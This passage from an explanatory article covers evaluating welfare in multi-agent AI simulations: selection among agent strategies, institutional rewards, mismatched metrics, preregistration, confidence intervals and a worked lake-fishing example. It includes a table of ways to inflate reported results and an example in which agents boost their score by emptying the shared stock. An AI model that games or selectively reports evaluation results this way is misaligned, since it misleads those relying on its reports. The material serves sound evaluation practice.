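| Users with a collective attitude | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| **Groups of 64** | | | |
| Final welfare | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Users with a collective attitude | 11% | 9% | 19% |

Large groups ended with low welfare in all three games. In the collective risk game they scored 23%, no better than the roughly 24% that a group of 64 scores when every agent defects. Universal defection scores above zero because the lowest possible total occurs when contributions fall just short of the threshold, so that many agents contribute and nobody benefits.

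Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some of them consist entirely of collective agents, and these groups earn enough to be copied. If half of the users are collective, one in 16 groups of four is entirely collective, while a group of 64 practically never is. But the incentives also change with group size, since a contributor to the public goods game gets back half of its contribution in a group of four and only about 3% in a group of 64. The study doesn't separate these explanations. In a robustness check, quadrupling the number of games per generation hardly changed the results, which is some evidence against the first explanation because more games leave less room for lucky groupings.

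The share of collective users is a poor measure of welfare. In the resource game with groups of four, stronger selection lowered that share but raised welfare, because it favoured Gemini, whose selfish strategies also manage the resource well in small groups. In the public goods game with groups of 64, selection instead favoured GPT's selfish strategies, which spread to 65% of users, although groups using only these strategies earn close to the lowest possible total. Gemini's selfish strategies would have produced much higher welfare, but they ended with only 16% of users.

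The study describes where selection leads but doesn't estimate how long real users would take to get there. The strategies came from small models with little reasoning effort, the agents couldn't communicate, and users could revise a strategy only by changing their model or attitude. The results are a good reason to be wary of copying whatever earns the most, but they are weak evidence of what would happen in any particular service.

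### The cost of paying for cooperation

An institution can try to reverse selection against cooperators by rewarding them, but it has to fund the rewards. Researchers have mostly looked for the cheapest incentive that reaches a target level of cooperation. In *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025) instead maximised the population's total payoff minus the institution's spending.

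In their main example, a cooperator pays a cost $c$ to give its partner a larger benefit $b$. The institution spends $\theta$ on each cooperator, who receives $a\theta$. If $a$ is below 1, part of the money is lost on the way. With $i$ cooperators in the population, welfare net of cost is

$$i\,\bigl(b - c + (a-1)\theta\bigr).$$

A larger reward makes cooperation more common but, when $a$ is below 1, it also makes each cooperator worth less to the group.

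Suppose there are 100 agents, with $b = 2$, $c = 1$ and $a = 0.8$. Agents copy others by a rule like the one in the previous study, with the payoff gap multiplied by 0.1. If new types appear only rarely, the whole population is almost always of one type, and the model's formula gives the following long-run frequencies of cooperation.

| Reward per cooperator | Long-run cooperation | Long-run welfare per agent, net of cost |
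|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 90% | 0.62 |
| 1.7 | 97% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 99.7% | 0.60 |
| 3 | almost 100% | 0.40 |

An institution that wants 90% cooperation at the lowest cost would pay a reward of 1.55, while one that maximises welfare would pay about 1.7. An institution that only wants more frequent cooperation would keep raising the reward, even though a reward of 5 would use up the entire benefit of cooperating.

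Minimising cost and maximising welfare don't always conflict. Nguyen and colleagues found that when selection is weak and rewards lose value on the way to the agents, the smallest reward that meets the target is best for both. If $a$ is above 1, welfare rises without limit as the institution spends more. That rise is weak evidence of cooperation, because each point spent creates more than one point whatever the agents do with it.

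The 2025 paper also simulated 10,000 agents on a grid, where each agent played its four neighbours for 50 generations. When the institution rewarded cooperators only while their number was below a threshold, some rewards produced higher welfare than the cheapest reward that achieved about the same level of cooperation.

Both this work and its sequel measure welfare only until one type has taken over the population, which is unusual. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, add up welfare over all the steps in which the population still contains both types. This total leaves out the long run, and slow transitions can score higher simply because they last longer. With 100 agents and very strong selection, a reward that exactly balances the two types scores about two thirds more than a slightly larger one that lets cooperators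 win quickly.

This affects the comparison between reward and punishment. In the 2026 model, the institution can instead spend $\theta$ on each defector to lower its payoff by $\hat a\theta$. Nguyen and colleagues prove that when reward and punishment are equally efficient, reward gives higher welfare if their efficiency is above a threshold, which is only about 0.09 for 100 agents. But their total excludes the periods when everyone cooperates, in which punishment costs the institution nothing while reward must be paid to every agent.

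The ranking in the example above reverses when welfare is measured over the long run. With an efficiency of 0.8 and spending of 1.7 per targeted agent, reward and punishment both lead to 97% cooperation, but long-run welfare per agent is 0.64 with reward and about 0.86 with punishment. The punishment figure includes the heavy losses from the 3% of the time when everyone defects and the institution punishes them all.

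## Selecting a method and reporting the results

Developers often test many variants of a method, keep the best one and publish its score. If they select by one measure and report another, the published score may not be the best they achieved on the reported measure. Of the two rising trajectories in the third section, final welfare favours the late riser, 10 points to 7. If the developer then publishes average welfare, the late riser scores 2.5, although the rejected early riser would have scored 5.5. This mismatch can be unintentional, for example when different people write the selection and reporting code.

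### Metric aggregation divergence

Zhang and colleagues call this problem metric aggregation divergence. They study policy searches with three stages. An optimiser simulates many candidate policies and keeps the promising ones, a tournament retests those and picks a winner, and a statistical stage calculates a confidence interval for the winner's performance. Programmers tend to use whichever summary is easiest to compute at each stage. In the preprint's sample code, the optimiser uses the last value of a trajectory, the tournament uses the mean, and the statistical stage uses a ten-step rolling mean. Each stage works correctly on its own, so the software reports no error.

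In the simple ecology simulation mentioned in the third section, mismatched summaries changed the winner in 83% of 300 searches. The new winners' average welfare was 2.19 units lower (95% confidence interval 2.01 to 2.39) than that of the policies a single shared summary would have chosen. In a second simulation, about regulating companies, the winner never changed in 300 searches. The policies in that simulation ranked almost identically by final and average welfare (rank correlation 0.991).

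The 83% figure shows how bad the problem can get but doesn't measure how common it is. The researchers built the ecology so that welfare would rise and fall over time, and they warn that the figure depends on the ecology's settings. The loss is also partly built into the comparison, because the benchmark winner was the policy with the best average welfare, so a different winner was almost bound to do worse on that measure. A smaller experiment, in which the optimiser used final values and the tournament used means, isolates the effect better. Its published effect size corresponds to rank reversals in about 8% of cases, compared with none when both stages used the same summary.

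The preprint's most realistic test is weaker evidence about final and average welfare than it looks. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the structure of a published program for choosing epidemic policies, and its stages picked different winners in 64.2% of 500 runs. But the optimiser tested policies that sometimes acted at random, while the later stages removed the randomness and picked the winner by a sum of rescaled costs that the optimiser never used. In a separate check on the same epidemic model, however, final values and means ranked policies in almost exactly opposite orders (correlation −0.999).

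### One function for every stage

The proposed remedy is a "metric contract", in which the developer writes one function that turns a trajectory into a score, and every stage has to call it. All stages produced the same winner in 100 out of 100 checks. The researchers have a stake in the idea, since it was already the central principle of their own simulation software, described in *HEAS* (Zhang, Nie and Zhao, 2025). Still, the contract adds only about 3% to the running time and is hard to argue against.

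A shared function can't correct a bad choice of measure. If it returns final welfare, the group that empties the lake in the last month will score best at every stage. It also can't guarantee equal test conditions. If one stage tests agents with exploration and another without, the function will receive different trajectories.

When a developer tests several variants and reports the highest estimate, luck tends to make that estimate too high. Suppose ten variants all have a true welfare of 40, and the estimate for each has a standard error of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 43 on average. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) calls this maximisation bias. A common solution is to test the selected variant again on new random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random events) and report only the new results. This gives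 a fair estimate for that variant. But Patterson and colleagues point out that the developer may have discarded a better variant because of bad luck, and the new confidence interval doesn't reflect that risk.

### A reporting procedure

1. State the question and the kind of time: rounds, episodes or generations.
2. Fix the primary measure, the final window and the horizon before the main runs.
3. Plot the welfare trajectory for every seed.
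4. Report both average and final welfare, with confidence intervals over independent runs.
5. Test the difference between methods on the same seeds.
6. Repeat the analysis with other windows, and run the agents with other horizons.
7. Report how the agents shared the welfare and how much of any shared stock remained.
8. If the agents had support that they will lose in use, remove it and keep measuring.

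### Fixing the measure in advance

Evaluators should choose the primary measure based on how people will use the agents. If they choose it after seeing the results, they can pick whichever measure favours the method they prefer. For example, measuring average welfare, and final welfare over three different windows, at each of three horizons gives twelve ways to compare two methods. If the methods were equally good and the twelve comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one difference looked significant at the 5% level. The real chance is lower because the comparisons overlap, but still well above 5%.

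Scientists in other fields address this with preregistration, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that researchers who experiment on AI agents should do the same. She tested whether language models show anchoring, a bias in which an arbitrary number pulls later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have supported almost any conclusion by publishing the results from only some of the combinations.

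In her template, the researcher states the primary outcome, the statistical test, the decision rule, the exact models and prompts, and the rules for excluding data. The researcher also reports how many prompts and models they tried in pilot runs. The plan can include choices that depend on early results, as long as the rule for making them is fixed in advance. For example, an evaluator could commit to doubling the horizon if welfare is still rising at the end of the pilot runs.

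Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions without anyone knowing. She is replying to some economists who see little point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can repeat it. Her argument seems right, because repeating the published version doesn't reveal the unpublished ones.

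A researcher could still get around preregistration by running everything first and then registering the version that worked. Asking about pilot runs helps only if the researcher answers honestly. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) notes that preregistration commits researchers to a plan but doesn't verify what they ran. Preregistration therefore protects better against self-deception than against fraud. *Reproducibility* (2025) found that AI research venues did not require preregistration.

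### Enough independent runs

Confidence intervals for welfare should be based on the variation between runs. The 60 months of a single run aren't 60 independent observations, because each month depends on the ones before. With $n$ runs, a mean of $\bar M$ and a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, the usual 95% interval is

$$\bar M \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The multiplier $t$ is 4.30 for three runs, 2.26 for ten, and close to 1.96 for a very large number of runs. The interval therefore extends about $2.5s$ in each direction with three runs and about $0.7s$ with ten.

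This formula assumes that the results roughly follow a bell curve. The bootstrap needs fewer assumptions. The evaluator draws $n$ results at random from the original $n$, allowing repeats, calculates their mean, and does this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of those means. With very few runs, the bootstrap isn't a good alternative to the formula. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), bootstrap intervals based on three runs are too narrow.

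No formula for a confidence interval can account for a kind of failure that didn't occur in any of the runs. Patterson and colleagues tested a learning algorithm that did very badly in about 5% of runs. With ten runs, there is a 60% chance of seeing none of these failures, in which case the estimated mean will be too high and the interval too narrow. They consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and even 30 can be too few if the results are heavily skewed.

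Published papers have often fallen short of this. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers on teams of learning agents and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. They recommend ten training runs and 95% intervals as a default. Their protocol is for agents that share one reward, so it doesn't address how to combine separate payoffs.

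### Comparing methods on the same seeds

Some runs are harder than others, for example because fish happen to grow slowly. If both methods face the same random events, much of this variation cancels out. With $n$ shared seeds, the variance of the estimated difference between methods A and B is

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n},$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations between runs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two methods' results across seeds. With separate seeds, the last term disappears. If the standard deviations are equal and $\rho$ is 0.9, sharing seeds reduces the variance by 90%, as much as running ten times as many separate seeds.

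*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared tax policies with and without a universal basic income in a simulated economy of 100 households, running both on the same 22 seeds. In one version, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth by 0.039. Pairing the runs by seed gave a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027 for the change, while treating them as unrelated gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

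Pairing helps less when the seed controls only part of the randomness. A language model provider may not let users fix the model's random choices, in which case two runs with the same seed can soon diverge. If the paired results are negatively correlated, pairing makes the estimate less precise. Evaluators should also avoid judging a difference by whether two separate intervals overlap. As Patterson and colleagues note, the intervals can overlap even when a paired test shows a clear difference.

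### A worked example

Suppose a cooperative wants AI agents to manage fishing on a lake for the next 20 years. It compares three methods in simulations where five agents fish for 60 months and know when the run will end. Method A gives each agent a fixed quota. Method B lets agents negotiate, with a moderator program chairing. Method C lets each agent set its own limit.

Most of the 20 years come after the first 60 months, so the cooperative registers final welfare over the last six months as its primary measure. Average welfare also matters because the cooperative will start with new agents on the real lake, so any slow start in the simulation would happen again. The invented results below are in tons of fish per month, rounded to whole tons for each seed.

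| Seed | A, average | B, average | C, average | A, final | B, final | C, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 33 | 36 | 34 | 38 | 42 |
| 2 | 40 | 37 | 41 | 41 | 43 | 48 |
| 3 | 38 | 37 | 38 | 38 | 43 | 47 |
| 4 | 43 | 41 | 44 | 44 | 45 | 52 |
| 5 | 32 | 28 | 33 | 31 | 34 | 38 |
| 6 | 39 | 39 | 40 | 39 | 45 | 48 |
| 7 | 36 | 34 | 37 | 36 | 38 | 44 |
| 8 | 42 | 41 | 43 | 42 | 46 | 50 |
| 9 | 35 | 32 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 42 |
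| 10 | 40 | 38 | 41 | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| **Mean** | 38.0 | 36.0 | 38.8 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| **95% interval** | 35.5 to 40.5 | 33.0 to 39.0 | 36.2 to 41.4 | 35.1 to 40.9 | 37.9 to 44.1 | 42.9 to 49.1 |

For A's final welfare, the standard deviation between seeds is 4.0, so the interval extends $2.26 \times 4.0/\sqrt{10} \approx 2.9$ tons either side of 38.0. This interval overlaps B's. B's lead over A on the ten seeds is 4, 2, 5, 1, 3, 6, 2, 4, 0 and 3 tons. These differences have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of only 1.83, so the interval for the mean lead is much narrower.

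| Paired difference | Average welfare | Final welfare |
|---|---|---|
| B minus A | −2.0 (−2.8 to −1.2) | +3.0 (1.7 to 4.3) |
| C minus A | +0.8 (0.5 to 1.1) | +8.0 (7.4 to 8.6) |

If the runs had been unrelated, the interval for B's lead in final welfare would have been −0.9 to 6.9. Three methods give three pairs to compare, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for multiple comparisons. Dividing the 5% error rate by three gives a wider paired interval of 1.3 to 4.7, which still excludes zero.

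So far C looks best on both measures. The remaining checks change that.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish left after the last catch (tons) | 50 | 50 | 2 |
| Final welfare over the last 12 months | 38.0 | 40.8 | 42.0 |
| Worst-off agent's catch per month, last six months | 7.1 | 7.5 | 8.4 |

C's agents left 48 tons less in the lake than A's, which is 8 tons a month over six months and 0.8 over 60. These are exactly C's leads over A, so C's entire gain came from emptying the lake. C's lead over A also halves in the longer window, from 8 tons to 4, as expected from a single large catch. B's lead barely changes, from 3.0 to 2.8, and B's worst-off agent also does better than A's.

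The cooperative should choose B. Over the first 60 months B catches 120 tons less than A, but it then catches 3 tons more each month and makes up the difference after another 40 months. Over 20 years it catches 420 tons more in total. Even at the unfavourable ends of both intervals, it would catch over 100 tons more than A.

This recommendation holds only if the moderator stays and costs less than the value of the 420 tons it helps to produce. When the cooperative removed the moderator and let the agents continue for 24 months, B's catch fell to 35 tons a month, below A's 38. The calculation also assumes that B's level in months 55 to 60 will last another 15 years, which only longer runs can test. If the cooperative had a five-year lease and had to leave the stock intact, A would be the better choice.

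### How to inflate each measure

A developer who wants a method to look good has many options, and most of them leave traces in some other figure.

| Tactic | Measure it raises | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out early periods as a "warm-up" | Average | Average over the whole run |
| Cut bad episodes short | Both | Results with a longer limit |
| Choose the window after seeing the results | Final | Results for other windows |
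| Report the best moment in training as the end | Final | Welfare at the last test |
| Use up a shared stock | Both | The remaining stock |
| Divide by the number of surviving agents | Both | Welfare per original agent |
| Count outside payments to the agents as welfare | Both | Welfare net of payments |
| Leave out failed runs | Both | Trajectories for every seed started |
| Report only favourable environments | Both | Results for the full set |

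Excluding the early periods as a warm-up can reverse a ranking by average welfare. In the third section's example, the learner averaged 4.82 over 30 periods, behind the other method's steady 6. Without the first ten periods, the learner averages 6.17 and ranks first. Excluding early periods is legitimate when they won't recur in use, but the evaluator should say so and report the full average as well.

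Time limits on episodes can have a similar effect without intent to mislead. Patterson and colleagues tested a learning algorithm on a task in which a car must get up a hill. When they ended episodes after 200 steps instead of 10,000, the algorithm's average performance looked better and more consistent because agents that got stuck stopped losing points sooner.

Reporting the highest welfare measured during training tends to overstate welfare, because the highest score is partly luck. If true welfare is constantly 10 and each of 20 tests has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the best test will show about 11.9 on average. Gorsane and colleagues recommend scoring the best joint policy found during training, but they test it again on ten times as many episodes, which removes most of the luck. Their measure makes sense if the developer saves that policy and uses it. It is a poor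 guide to how agents will perform if they keep learning, and it misses late declines like OCSD's on the household tasks.

The interquartile mean can also hide failed runs. It leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results so that a few extreme values don't dominate, and Gorsane and colleagues recommend it for combining results across tasks. But if a method fails catastrophically in one run out of ten, the interquartile mean over runs of a single task can leave out every failure. Patterson and colleagues object to it for that reason, although they consider it useful across environments of very different difficulty.

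Selecting environments is harder to detect because readers see only the ones the developer reports. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed published results for two team-learning algorithms, QMIX and VDN, on 14 maps from the video game StarCraft. QMIX performed better over the full set. On a selection of six maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), the two performed about equally well, and VDN appeared to learn from less experience. Six maps was a normal number for papers in the field, so a reader would have had no reason to be suspicious.
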